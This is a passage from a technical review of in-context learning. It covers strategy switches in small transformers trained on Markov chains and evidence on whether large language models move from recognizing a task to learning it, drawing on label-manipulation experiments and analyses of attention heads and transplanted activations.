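| Bigram inference | Mostly on the previous symbol | Mostly on symbols that followed the current one |
| Bigram retrieval | Mostly on the previous symbol | Spread widely |

These measures separate the two bigram strategies from each other and from the unigram strategies, but we need the predictions or the traced circuits to tell the two unigram strategies apart.

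Park and colleagues saw the same sequence of patterns while training a network with one attention head per layer on 64 chains. The second layer's attention was fairly even during unigram inference, matched earlier occurrences during bigram inference, and became even again during bigram retrieval. Between two strategies, the layer's attention closely resembled a weighted average of the patterns for those strategies. This suggests that the same head gradually changed its role.

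### Looking for stored chains in neurons

If a transformer retrieves chains, their transition probabilities must be somewhere in its weights. Park and colleagues looked for them in the 256 neurons of the second feedforward network. They passed each neuron's output weights through the transformer's final steps to get a probability for each possible next symbol. For each of 100 randomly chosen rows of the training chains' transition matrices, they found the neuron with the closest probabilities.

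With 256 neurons, some will be close to a row by chance, so the search was repeated for rows from new chains. The table gives the average KL divergence between each row and its closest neuron.

| Number of training chains | Rows from training chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An untrained network scored 0.34. With four chains, the neurons matched training rows much better than new ones, which is good evidence that the network stored the training rows. Four chains have only 40 rows, so each row could have its own neuron. With 64 chains there are 640 rows, more than the number of neurons, and the difference between the matches to training rows and new rows is small. Park and colleagues found that reproducing a row then required combining more neurons, so searching single neurons would miss much of what such a network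 had stored.

Changing the size of the feedforward networks gave further evidence that they store the chains. With one-sixteenth of the usual number of neurons, both retrieval strategies became much weaker, and bigram inference appeared with only 32 training chains. With four times the usual number, a transformer trained on 64 chains never showed bigram inference. However, the size of the feedforward networks could also affect how quickly the transformer learns each strategy.

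### What could change within one context?

Two circuits may run at every context length while their relative influence changes. The network adds their outputs before converting the total into probabilities, so a circuit that favours all symbols about equally has little effect on the result. Its influence grows as it favours some symbols more strongly over others. Park and colleagues suggest that several strategies could share one attention head by using different parts of the vectors. They had expected a single head to produce sharper transitions than many heads, but the phase diagrams for one and 16 heads were similar.

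Another possibility is a single circuit whose result changes as counts accumulate. For bigrams without a start symbol, the induction-head formula of D'Angelo and colleagues becomes

P(next symbol is j) = [g · M(j) + R(j)] / [g · M + R]

M(j) is the number of times j has followed the current symbol, R(j) is the number of times j has appeared elsewhere, and M and R are the totals over all symbols. A match gets g times as much weight as any other position, where g is a constant.

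If the current symbol is new, M is zero and the circuit predicts from unigram frequencies. If g is 100 and one of ten earlier positions matches, that match gets 92% of the weight. In a ten-state chain with equally common symbols, the chance that the current symbol is new is roughly 35% after ten symbols and 4% after 30. One induction head with a fixed g could therefore appear to switch gradually from unigram to bigram inference when its predictions are averaged over many sequences.

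The encode-pool-decode circuit can also produce more than one strategy. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to spread its attention evenly, which prevents an induction head from forming. When each position's vector had about 100 numbers, enough to represent every possible transition, all four strategies still appeared across different training conditions.

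Even a small imperfection in the decoder can change what the circuit does on a new chain. In the earlier example, the new chain switches with probability 0.6, so φ approaches 0.2, while the memorizing predictor converges to 0.9. A decoder that doesn't receive the context length must make the same prediction for φ = 0.2 at every length. In training, this value comes mainly from short contexts, such as three switches and two repeats, where it is still uncertain which stored chain produced the context. By a rough calculation, the best single prediction is about 0.83. Predicting 0.83 instead of 0.9 roughly halves the KL divergence from the new chain without any second circuit.

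A third possibility is a gate, in which one part of the network summarizes the context and that summary controls another part. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, found this kind of control in deeper transformers trained on linear regression. Their tasks form a tree, and each task's coefficients depend only on the branches along one path, which passes through four of the 15 branching points in a four-level tree. Early layers compute the first part of the path, and feedforward networks use the result to determine which information the next attention layer extracts.

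Raj and Reddy tested this by replacing keys inside the network and confirmed that the intermediate summary controls what later layers extract. With a Gaussian prior, a single layer can do just as well, because the first results don't affect which information is most useful next. Their theory assumes unlimited examples, so it shows that context can control later processing but not that a longer context causes a switch.

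A two-layer network has fewer places where a gate could act. In both bigram circuits, the first attention layer mostly copies the previous symbol, so the second layer's query mainly reflects the last two symbols and contains little information about how well the stored chains fit the whole context. In a network with one head per layer, that information could therefore affect the strategy mainly through the final feedforward network. A gate there is hard to distinguish from a single circuit with a complicated decoder.

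### Telling the mechanisms apart

Disabling connections at different context lengths would help, because the three mechanisms predict different results.

| Mechanism | Which connections matter | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits | Different ones at short and long lengths | Disabling one circuit mainly harms predictions at the lengths where it dominates |
| One circuit | Largely the same ones throughout | Disabling the circuit harms both strategies |
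| A gate | The gate's inputs, as well as the circuit in use | Replacing the gate's input changes the strategy, even if the symbol counts stay the same |

A circuit that seems unimportant could still take over when researchers disable another, so they should also disable both together. A test of the gate must replace only the signal that controls the strategy. Swapping the entire output of the second attention layer would also change the evidence, which would change the prediction even if the model had only one circuit.

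Gibson and colleagues' method could provide much of this information without training new networks. Each run produces a prediction at every position, but the researchers average the effect of disabling a connection over the whole sequence. Reporting the effect separately at 20, 100 and 250 symbols would show whether the important connections change. The best networks to test would be those that show early ascent, on both seen and new chains.

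Park and colleagues' attention maps cover every position in a sequence, but their analysis compares stages of training rather than positions. Yan and colleagues followed a network's internal weights on its stored chains as the context grew. Their results show retrieval becoming more certain but don't trace a change of circuit. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) points out that existing studies of language models' internal computation also don't explain how it changes as repetition strengthens the evidence in a prompt.

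## Do large language models move from recognizing a task to learning it?

Nobody can calculate what a large language model would predict if it used retrieval or inference, because its training text contains an unknown number of tasks. Researchers instead change the labels in a prompt and see how the model's answers change.

### Correct, random and meaningless labels

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates task recognition from task learning. The answer of a model that only recognizes the task depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input, whereas a model that learns the task picks up that pairing from the examples. The test compares three kinds of prompt, shown here for film reviews.

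| Labels in the prompt | Label on a favourable review | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition |
| Meaningless | "0" throughout one prompt, perhaps "1" throughout another | Learning |

In the prompts with meaningless labels, Pan and colleagues also removed any wording that would reveal the task. They reassigned the labels for every prompt because the models already associated "0" with negative reviews.

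The experiments used 16 classification datasets and prompts with 8 to 32 examples. The models were four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, and two families of open models, OPT (up to 66 billion) and LLaMA (up to 65 billion). With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size and every number of examples. Even with eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about ten percentage points, and the smallest OPT model by about five.

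With meaningless labels, small models hardly improved as the number of examples grew, but large ones improved a lot. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with meaningless labels as with correct ones. With 32, the largest models did much better with meaningless labels than with random ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but it was still less accurate than with correct labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

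The two sets of results come from different prompts, so they don't establish that large models switch from recognition to learning at around 16 examples. One set uses random labels, which give the model nothing to learn, and the other uses meaningless labels, which give it little to recognize. Neither shows which ability the model relies on when it could use both and they would lead to different answers.

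### Random labels in longer prompts

Lin and Lee predict that accuracy with random labels should eventually fall as the context grows. In their regression theory, an ideal predictor first retrieves a known task and later fits the labels in the context, even if those labels are uninformative. The prediction is based on an upper bound on the error, which can rise without the error itself rising, so the prediction needed an experimental test.

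They extended an earlier experiment by Min and colleagues, in which random labels had done little harm with up to 32 examples. Testing more examples required models that accept longer inputs, so they used Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, two sizes of Llama 2, and GPT-4. On five classification datasets, error with random labels eventually rose. With correct labels, error began to rise only with many more examples. The correct labels served as a control, because a model may do worse on a long prompt whatever the labels are.

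Pan and colleagues stopped at 32 examples, so their flat results could be the early part of the same curve. A rough calculation shows why the harm might take so long to appear. Suppose there are two labels, and a model initially assigns the usual labeling 1,000 times the probability of random labeling. If it also assigns each label a 10% chance of being wrong in the usual task, random labels will overturn the initial odds after about 14 examples on average. At 30%, it takes about 79 examples.

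### A switch in GPT-4's arithmetic

Lin and Lee's clearest evidence for a switch comes from a task in which recognition and learning give different answers. They showed GPT-4 examples such as 73 (?) 80 = 154, in which a question mark replaced the operator and the answer was the sum of the two two-digit numbers plus one. GPT-4 then had to complete a new problem. The table converts GPT-4's error rates into the percentage of answers that followed each rule, ordinary addition or addition plus one.

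| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | 64% | 2% | 35% |
| 2 | 66% | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 51% | 40% | 10% |
| 8 | 21% | 76% | 4% |
| 16 | 15% | 83% | 2% |

With no examples, GPT-4 often replied that it needed more information. With one or two, it treated the problem as addition, even though the answers in the examples were wrong for ordinary addition. By eight examples, it mostly followed the rule in the prompt. This meets the definition of a strategy change used for small transformers. If the goal is ordinary addition, it is also a case of bounded efficacy, because a few examples with wrong answers improve performance but more of them reduce it.

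The evidence for early ascent in language models is weaker. Lin and Lee point to GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where its accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. They suggest that a single example can lead a model to retrieve the wrong skill. One of their prompts gave an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, then a similar English question about bananas. GPT-3.5 should have translated the second question, but it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. For the general pattern, Lin and Lee also cite an earlier explanation by Xie and colleagues, that the unusual format of a prompt with examples distracts the model at first, and the LAMBADA scores fit either explanation.

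### Tasks that one example cannot define

Some tasks need several examples because one doesn't contain enough information. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two tasks on LLaMA-7B. In the knowledge task, the model had to name a country's capital. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 70% after one example and improved only slightly after that. In the categorization task, it had to label strings of up to ten random letters with 0 if they had fewer than six letters and 1 otherwise. Its accuracy rose gradually and passed 80% only after more than seven examples.

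This is the pattern we would expect if recognition were fast and learning slow, because a single country and its capital identify a relation the model already knows, while one short string labelled 0 fits many possible rules. But the tasks also differ in how often guessing succeeds, which is about half the time for the strings and almost never for the capitals. LLaMA also reads text in pieces that can contain several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. Some of the slow improvement may therefore come from the difficulty of the task rather than the need to learn its rule. Zheng and colleagues also found slow improvement on a task where the label depended on whether the second of two numbers was at least as large as the first. Accuracy was 57% with eight examples and 71% with 16.

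### Flipped labels

Consistently swapping the usual labels is a harder test than using meaningless ones, because the model has to override what the words normally mean. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, given up to eight examples. The table gives some results for the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, AG News contains news stories sorted by topic, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences labeled by how they are logically related.

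| Dataset | Correct, no examples | Correct, eight correct examples | Usual label, eight flipped examples | Flipped label, eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90% | 93% | 47% | 53% |
| IMDB | 92% | 94% | 48% | 52% |
| AG News | 76% | 86% | 44% | 21% |
| MNLI | 61% | 78% | 59% | 27% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels from a few examples, mainly because 0% of their answers were both correct and consistent with the flipped labels. But flipping changes every label, so an answer that matches the flipped label is always wrong by the original one, and any model would score 0%.

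In the table, one flipped example lowered accuracy on film reviews by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. With eight, the model could be halfway through switching to the flipped labels, or it could be guessing, since both would produce about 50% of each label. More examples would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model is learning, the share of flipped labels should approach 90%, about as high as its ordinary accuracy. The prompts also began by telling the model to classify the sentiment of the review, which is the ordinary task.

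Other recent results suggest that eight examples are too few. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model adopted flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with just over a billion weights, learned flipped labels to some extent, and that transformers gained the most from additional examples. The paper measures improvement, though, and a model can improve a lot on flipped labels and still get most of them wrong.

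Accounts of a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues differ. Krishna Kumar describes it as showing that smaller models struggle with flipped labels even after hundreds of examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites it as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Both could be right if the result depends on model size.

Flipped labels should affect a model much sooner than random ones, because every flipped label is evidence against the usual task, while half of all random labels agree with it. Under the earlier assumptions, with 30% of labels expected to be wrong, a model would switch away from the usual task after about eight flipped examples or about 79 random ones. This could explain why eight flipped examples affected Llama 3.1 so much more than 32 random ones affected the older models. But the calculation also predicts almost no loss of accuracy after a single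 flipped example, which doesn't fit the results.

### When more correct examples stop helping

If language models continue to learn from their prompts, their accuracy should keep rising as correct examples are added. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Banking77, a task in which a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose steadily and levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate than the 8B model when both had fewer examples, but the 8B model caught up as more were added, and the 70B model got worse at the highest number tested.

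By contrast, on grade-school maths problems and multiple-choice science questions, Llama 3.3 70B improved sharply with the first few examples and soon levelled off. Its translation improved only slightly. When the examples for graduate-level science questions included worked reasoning, accuracy stopped improving after four examples and then fell.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found a similar rise and fall on maths problems in four models with up to 8 billion weights. They also tested two Qwen2.5 models built for very long inputs, with 7 and 14 billion weights, giving them up to 1,300 examples. Both models' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples.

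Part of the explanation is that these tasks differ in how much a model can learn from the examples. A model can already do arithmetic, so a few examples are enough to show the expected format. In Banking77, showing every category once takes at least 77 examples. This difference doesn't explain why accuracy falls. Upasani and colleagues suggest that the examples compete for attention in very long prompts, but they did not test this directly.

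The examples in these experiments weren't deliberately mislabelled, so accuracy can't have fallen because the models learned a wrong rule. A late fall in accuracy with random labels therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has started to learn from them. The fall must also come earlier than it does with correct labels, as it did in Lin and Lee's experiment. Both studies varied the number of examples only for open models with at most 70 billion weights, and the strongest models of 2026 may handle long prompts better.

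### How the two abilities develop during pretraining

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied the three-label test to copies of language models saved during pretraining. The models had 410 million to 12 billion weights, and each prompt contained 16 examples. From one copy to the next, accuracy with random labels and accuracy with meaningless labels often moved in opposite directions, which the researchers take as evidence that recognition and learning compete. They counted a case of competition whenever one score rose and the other fell, both by more than one percentage point.

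In the three models with exact reported figures, the two scores moved in opposite directions in 38% to 56% of the intervals between saved copies. This is weak evidence of competition, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The figures also changed a lot with the number of copies examined. For the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, the figure was 13% with eight intermediate copies and 53% with 32.

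Wang and colleagues also measured the intensity of competition between the two abilities, or how much one declined for each gain in the other. Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy with correct labels (correlation −0.59). Model size may explain part of this correlation, because larger Pythia models generally had both less intense competition and higher accuracy. Competition also appeared earlier in pretraining in larger models and later in models trained on more data.

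Another experiment combined the copy of a one-billion-weight Pythia model that was best at recognition with the copy that was best at learning. The first received a prompt with random labels, the second received one with meaningless labels, and a weighted average of their probabilities gave the answer. This raised accuracy from 45% for the final model alone to 56%, above the 52% of a Pythia model with 12 billion weights. Two copies chosen at random reached 53%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the best ones. Combining the two kinds of prompt seems to help in itself, which suggests that recognition and learning provide partly different information.

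### Do random labels isolate recognition?

A model that learns from random labels will learn something false, so accuracy with random labels measures recognition minus any harm from learning. Pan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from their prompts, so random labels should hurt their accuracy more. If larger models were also better at recognition, the two effects could cancel out. The flat results for random labels therefore don't show that recognition stays the same as models grow.

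A model can also learn from random labels which words it may answer with. Liu tested the effect of this on six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, using prompts with eight examples. One task was to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. Random labels did little harm, but when every example had the label "cat", at most 12% of the answers for dogs were correct. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dogs was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were.

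Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. Across four models, these words received 42% to 67% of the probability, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models draw their answers from the labels in the prompt, whether or not those labels make sense, and that this contradicts Bayesian accounts of in-context learning. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow, because a prompt in which every label is "cat" is good evidence for the rule "always answer cat", just as a prompt full of nonsense labels is for the next label being nonsense. The results also fit Pan and colleagues' definition of recognition, which allows the set of labels to affect the answer. But they show that a model can use the labels in a prompt without learning the mapping, so only above-chance accuracy with meaningless labels is evidence of learning.

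Even that accuracy may come from copying. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, argue that how a model uses a prompt depends separately on whether it recognizes the task and whether any example resembles the query. They measured recognition by how highly a word that names the task, such as "capital", ranked in the model's internal activity at the label. They tested eight models with up to 40 billion parameters.

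| | Prompt contains a similar example | No similar example |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognizes the task | Uses both its own knowledge and the similar example's label | Uses its own knowledge, and more examples add little |
| Model doesn't recognize the task | Copies the similar example's label | Tends to repeat the first example's label |

When Zhao and colleagues included the query itself, wrongly labeled, among the examples, models that recognized the task didn't consistently follow either that label or their training. Smaller models more often copied the wrong label, while larger ones more often gave the answer they had learned in training. Recognizing the task and using the examples can therefore both affect the same answer, which makes a clean switch from one to the other less likely. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) instead tests whether the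 two abilities are separate inside the model, by disabling attention heads associated with each.

Copying could also explain why accuracy rises with more examples. A longer prompt is more likely to contain an example similar to the query, just as a longer context in the item-label task is more likely to contain a match. Upasani and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they compared ways of choosing examples for Llama 3.1 8B, the best result came from just 77 examples selected for their similarity to the query. Experiments on the number of examples therefore need to control for similarity. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a better chance of finding a match for a change of strategy.

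### What counts as a new task?

A prompt with meaningless labels may still use categories that are very familiar to the model. If a model can already distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, the examples only have to show which group is "0" and which is "1". There are two possible assignments, so one clear example would be enough. With three categories there are six. This is a much smaller problem than learning a new distinction, and it could be described as retrieving one of a few relabelled versions of a known task. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may connect the patterns in a prompt to concepts from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

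GPT-4's arithmetic raises the same problem. Its training text probably included many exercises in which the reader works out a hidden rule, and adding one to a sum is an easy rule to guess. Its answers do switch, but the model could be moving from a very common rule to a less common one that it also learned in training. In the Markov-chain experiments, researchers can rule this out by drawing a chain that was not in the training set. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether a task was new to the model.

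## What changes inside a language model as examples accumulate?

Experiments that change the labels in a prompt show that language models can use examples in two ways, task recognition and task learning, but they don't show whether separate parts of the model are responsible. If they are, one set of parts could lose influence as another gains it when the model moves from task recognition to task learning. But a single process that grew stronger with each example might produce the same answers. Researchers can test this in open models by removing parts of the network, or by copying its internal activity from a prompt with many examples into one with few or none.

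### Recognition heads and learning heads

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads. Each head adds a vector to a running total, and the model scores every word in its vocabulary by comparing the final total with that word's output vector. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* uses the output vectors of the labels in the prompt to give each head two scores:

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

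learning score = [average over wrong labels w of a · (u_c − u_w)] / ‖Pa‖

Here *a* is the vector the head adds at the end of the prompt, and *u_c* and *u_w* are the output vectors of the correct label and a wrong one. ‖*Pa*‖ is the length of the part of *a* in the space spanned by the label vectors. A head has a high recognition score if it strongly affects the labels, and a high learning score if its effect favours the correct label over the others.

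Suppose two labels have output vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. A head that adds 3 to both labels' scores has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A second head, which adds 1 for the correct label and subtracts 1 for the wrong one, scores 1.4 on both measures. If the second head's output were ten times smaller, its recognition score would fall to 0.14 but its learning score would stay at 1.4, because the recognition score measures the size of the effect and the learning score measures only its direction.

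The researchers gave each attention head two scores, one based on size and one on direction, using six models with 3 to 34 billion weights and seven classification datasets. The top 3% of heads on one score overlapped little with the top 3% on the other. This is weak evidence for two processes, because the two rankings could easily pick different heads even if there were only one process.

Recognition heads overlapped with induction heads much more than learning heads did. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning, as randomly chosen heads would. This may be partly due to the method. The researchers identified induction heads by how much they attend to the examples' labels, and recognition heads also attend to those labels, while learning heads attend mostly to the query.

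In Llama 3 8B, the learning heads were around layer 17 of 32 on average, and the recognition heads around layer 26. So the model starts to favour the correct label over the wrong ones before it raises the labels above unrelated words. This order applies within a single prediction and doesn't mean that learning comes first as examples accumulate.

### What happens without these heads

Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the prompt's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply. Removing the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. When the researchers scrambled the letters in each example's text, which left no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads made hardly any difference.

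They also added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples. In most models, the outputs of recognition heads restored much more accuracy than those of learning heads, but in the two Qwen models both worked about equally well. Learning heads did better when the task was writing a positive or negative film review, a task with no fixed set of labels.

These causal tests show that finding the possible labels and choosing among them depend on largely different heads. This distinction differs slightly from the one between recognition and learning in the label experiments. There, a model that recognizes sentiment classification can call a favourable review "positive" because of its training. Here, a head that does this would count as a learning head because it favours the correct label.

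When digits replace the labels, the model has to get the mapping from the examples. Removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy about as much as it did with the original labels, so at least some of these heads seem to use the examples. Removing the recognition heads had little effect with digits, which suggests that other heads raise the scores of digits.

*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) also reports two separable processes. Copying activity from late feedforward layers always transferred the type of task, while copying the running total transferred specific pairs of inputs and answers 62% of the time. However, the two could contribute in the same proportions at every context length. The experiments on recognition and learning heads always used eight examples, so they can't show whether the balance changes as examples accumulate.

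### Transplanting a task into a prompt without examples

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples from 0 to 32. Their prompts alternated between questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:". At the colon before the final answer, they saved the running total, a vector, from one layer, usually near the middle of the network. They then wrote it over the corresponding vector in a prompt without examples. If the model could now do the task, the saved vector had encoded the task.

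The experiments covered 14 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or picking the middle word of a list, on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. In 12 of the tasks, vectors taken after more examples restored more accuracy, roughly in proportion to the accuracy the model reached with the examples themselves. The exceptions were counting the colours and the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved at both with more examples, but even after 32 examples the vector restored less than half of their accuracy. Three Qwen3 models gave similar results overall, with four exceptions.

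The vector strengthens gradually from one example to the next, but within each example it appears only briefly. Vectors taken from other markers, such as the "Q" or the line break before "A", restored almost nothing in most tasks, however many examples came before them. When a task had two unrelated parts, such as giving an antonym and then naming a product's maker, the vector at the colon represented only the first part. The vector for the second part formed at the comma between the two answers. Copying the comma's vector gave 20% to 46% accuracy on the second part, depending on the model, while putting the colon's vector at the comma gave less than 1%.

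A simple classifier, by contrast, could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the markers once the prompt contained a full example. It also did well on nine list tasks that shared a vocabulary, so it wasn't relying only on the tasks' subject matter.

The evidence doesn't support calling the persistent signal recognition and the brief one learning. A classifier can find information that the model never uses. Many of the transplanted tasks were also familiar, so a more effective vector could reflect more confident recognition rather than learning.

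### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found heads whose outputs describe the task when translated directly into words. In a prompt about capitals, for instance, one head's top words included "cities" and "towns". They call a head a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of prompts of a given style, its ten highest-scoring words include at least one from a list of terms for the task. The study covers 17 tasks and 13 models, and its main results come from Llama 3.1 8B.

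With more examples, more heads met this criterion and their outputs grew larger. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of the heads. This correlation doesn't show that the heads improve accuracy, because anything that grows with the number of examples will correlate with accuracy if accuracy is also rising. The number of heads can also mislead, because a head whose task signal grows gradually will suddenly qualify when a task word enters its top ten, even though it was already active.

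Yang and colleagues also ran two causal experiments. In the first, they averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts containing only the query. This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, whereas outputs from a related task didn't have the same effect. In the second, they inserted scaled-up outputs from successful prompts into prompts that the model had answered wrongly, which corrected some of the answers.

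A stronger task signal can therefore produce a correct answer, but neither experiment shows that additional examples improve accuracy by strengthening this signal. To test this, researchers would have to add examples while holding the heads' outputs at their one-example level.

All 17 tasks are familiar and have simple names, so these heads probably contribute to recognition. If so, recognition keeps getting stronger as examples accumulate, at least on tasks where it gives the right answer. The content of the examples also matters. In a prompt about products and the companies that make them, the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" weakened the company signal and strengthened a competing signal for countries.

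### The same circuit with a stronger signal

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether new parts of the model take over. The prompts contained triples of arbitrary words in which the third word repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB), and the model had to complete a new triple. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten.

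Earlier work had found a three-stage circuit for this task. Some heads convert words into abstract variables, others continue the pattern of variables, and a third group retrieves the actual word. Wessel measured each head's causal effect by copying its output from one prompt into another. She used pairs of prompts with different rules to find the first two groups, and pairs with the same rule but different answers to find the retrieval heads. All three stages were already present with one example. With more examples, largely the same heads remained important and their effects grew up to eightfold, but no stage switched on suddenly. The pattern was much the same in Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking of the leading heads was less stable in Qwen 3 4B, but the changes mostly reordered heads that were already important.

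Copying the outputs of these heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. In prompts with no examples, copying the outputs of the last two stages raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while copying those of randomly chosen heads left it below 1%. Much of the circuit therefore works even without examples, once it receives a strong enough signal.

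This is good evidence against a handover in this task, though the method can miss heads that perform the same function for both rules. Because the words are arbitrary, the model also has no familiar task to recognize first, so a handover from recognition to learning was unlikely to appear.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how individual examples combine in function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of the attention heads that carry the task to the end of the prompt. For prompts with 3, 5 or 10 examples, they let those heads attend to only one example at a time and recorded the resulting vectors. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples had most of the effect of inserting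 the full prompt's vector.

The weights depend partly on how clearly the examples point to one rule. When two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule, the heads attended more to those that fitted only one, especially if the model could relate the examples to one another. Adding examples can therefore change which ones get the most weight without the model switching to a different process.

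### Rules that don't fit in one vector

Tasks differed most clearly in the older LLaMA-7B. When Zheng and colleagues transplanted a single vector, the model could name capitals without any examples. When they used the same method for a rule that labels strings of letters by length, accuracy was only slightly above chance. The information about that rule was spread over the positions of the examples' answers. For strings of mixed upper- and lower-case letters, copying the vectors at all those positions gave 63% accuracy, compared with 54% for the single vector, 72% for real examples and 50% for guessing.

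For capitals, the information also started at the answer positions, but it gathered into a single vector in later layers. This suggests that a model can condense a familiar relation into one vector, but not an unfamiliar rule. The counting tasks that were hard to transplant in Gemma 3 are similar, although Li and colleagues point out that copying one vector in one layer may miss information spread over several. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also found that internal changes differed between tasks. As the context grew, the paths traced by the model's internal vectors became straighter in ordinary text and grid worlds, but not consistently in tasks taught by examples.

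### Strengthening or handover?

For familiar tasks, the evidence favours gradual strengthening over a switch from one set of heads to another. As examples accumulate, transplanted vectors become more effective and heads that name the task become more active. Models do have separable recognition and learning heads, which a switch would require, but this doesn't show that one set replaces the other. Unfamiliar rules may follow a different pattern, though there is less evidence for this.

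Gradual strengthening could still make a model's answers switch within a few examples, as steadily growing evidence did in the earlier Bayesian calculations. Flipping the labels could distinguish this from a handover, because recognising the task and learning the new mapping would then favour different answers. In a handover, the internal signal for the usual label would fade as examples accumulated, whereas it would remain if the new mapping merely outweighed the old one. None of these experiments tracks the signals for both labels as the number of flipped examples grows.

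## Can the context length at which a language model switches be predicted?

If a language model's answers switch because evidence builds up from one example to the next, we should be able to use a formula for that build-up to predict how many examples the switch will take. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues propose such a formula, which closely matches the behaviour of several models. But they fitted it to data from both before and after the switch, so the match doesn't show that the formula could have predicted the switch.

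### The belief model

The formula describes two rival behaviours, such as giving a sentence its usual label or a flipped one. After N examples of the new behaviour, the log odds that the model will follow it are

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. The researchers call the resulting probability the model's belief, though they measure it as the probability the model gives to the matching answer.

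In a simple Bayesian calculation with independent examples, each example adds the same amount of evidence on average, so α would be 0. The discount is instead based on earlier studies, which found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the number of examples. If the nth example adds A/n^α, the total after N examples is about AN^(1−α)/(1−α), so γ equals A/(1−α).

The last term, am, describes activation steering, or adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it reads the prompt. To find the vector, the researchers subtracted the average activity for one kind of answer from the average for the other. The number m is the multiple of the vector they added, and a is the model's sensitivity to it. The formula assumes that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount at every context length, just as a different prior would.

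The two behaviours are equally likely when the log odds are zero. This gives

γN^(1−α) = −(b + am)

and so the midpoint is

N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b + am is positive, there is no midpoint, because the model favours the new behaviour before it has read any examples.

In an invented case with b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5 and a = 2, the midpoint without steering is (6/1.5)², or 16 examples. The table gives the probability of the new behaviour.

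| Examples | Steering against it (m = −1) | No steering | Steering towards it (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 27% |
| 8 | 2% | 15% | 56% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 32 | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| 64 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| **Midpoint** | 28 examples | 16 examples | 7 examples |

### Persona questions and flipped labels

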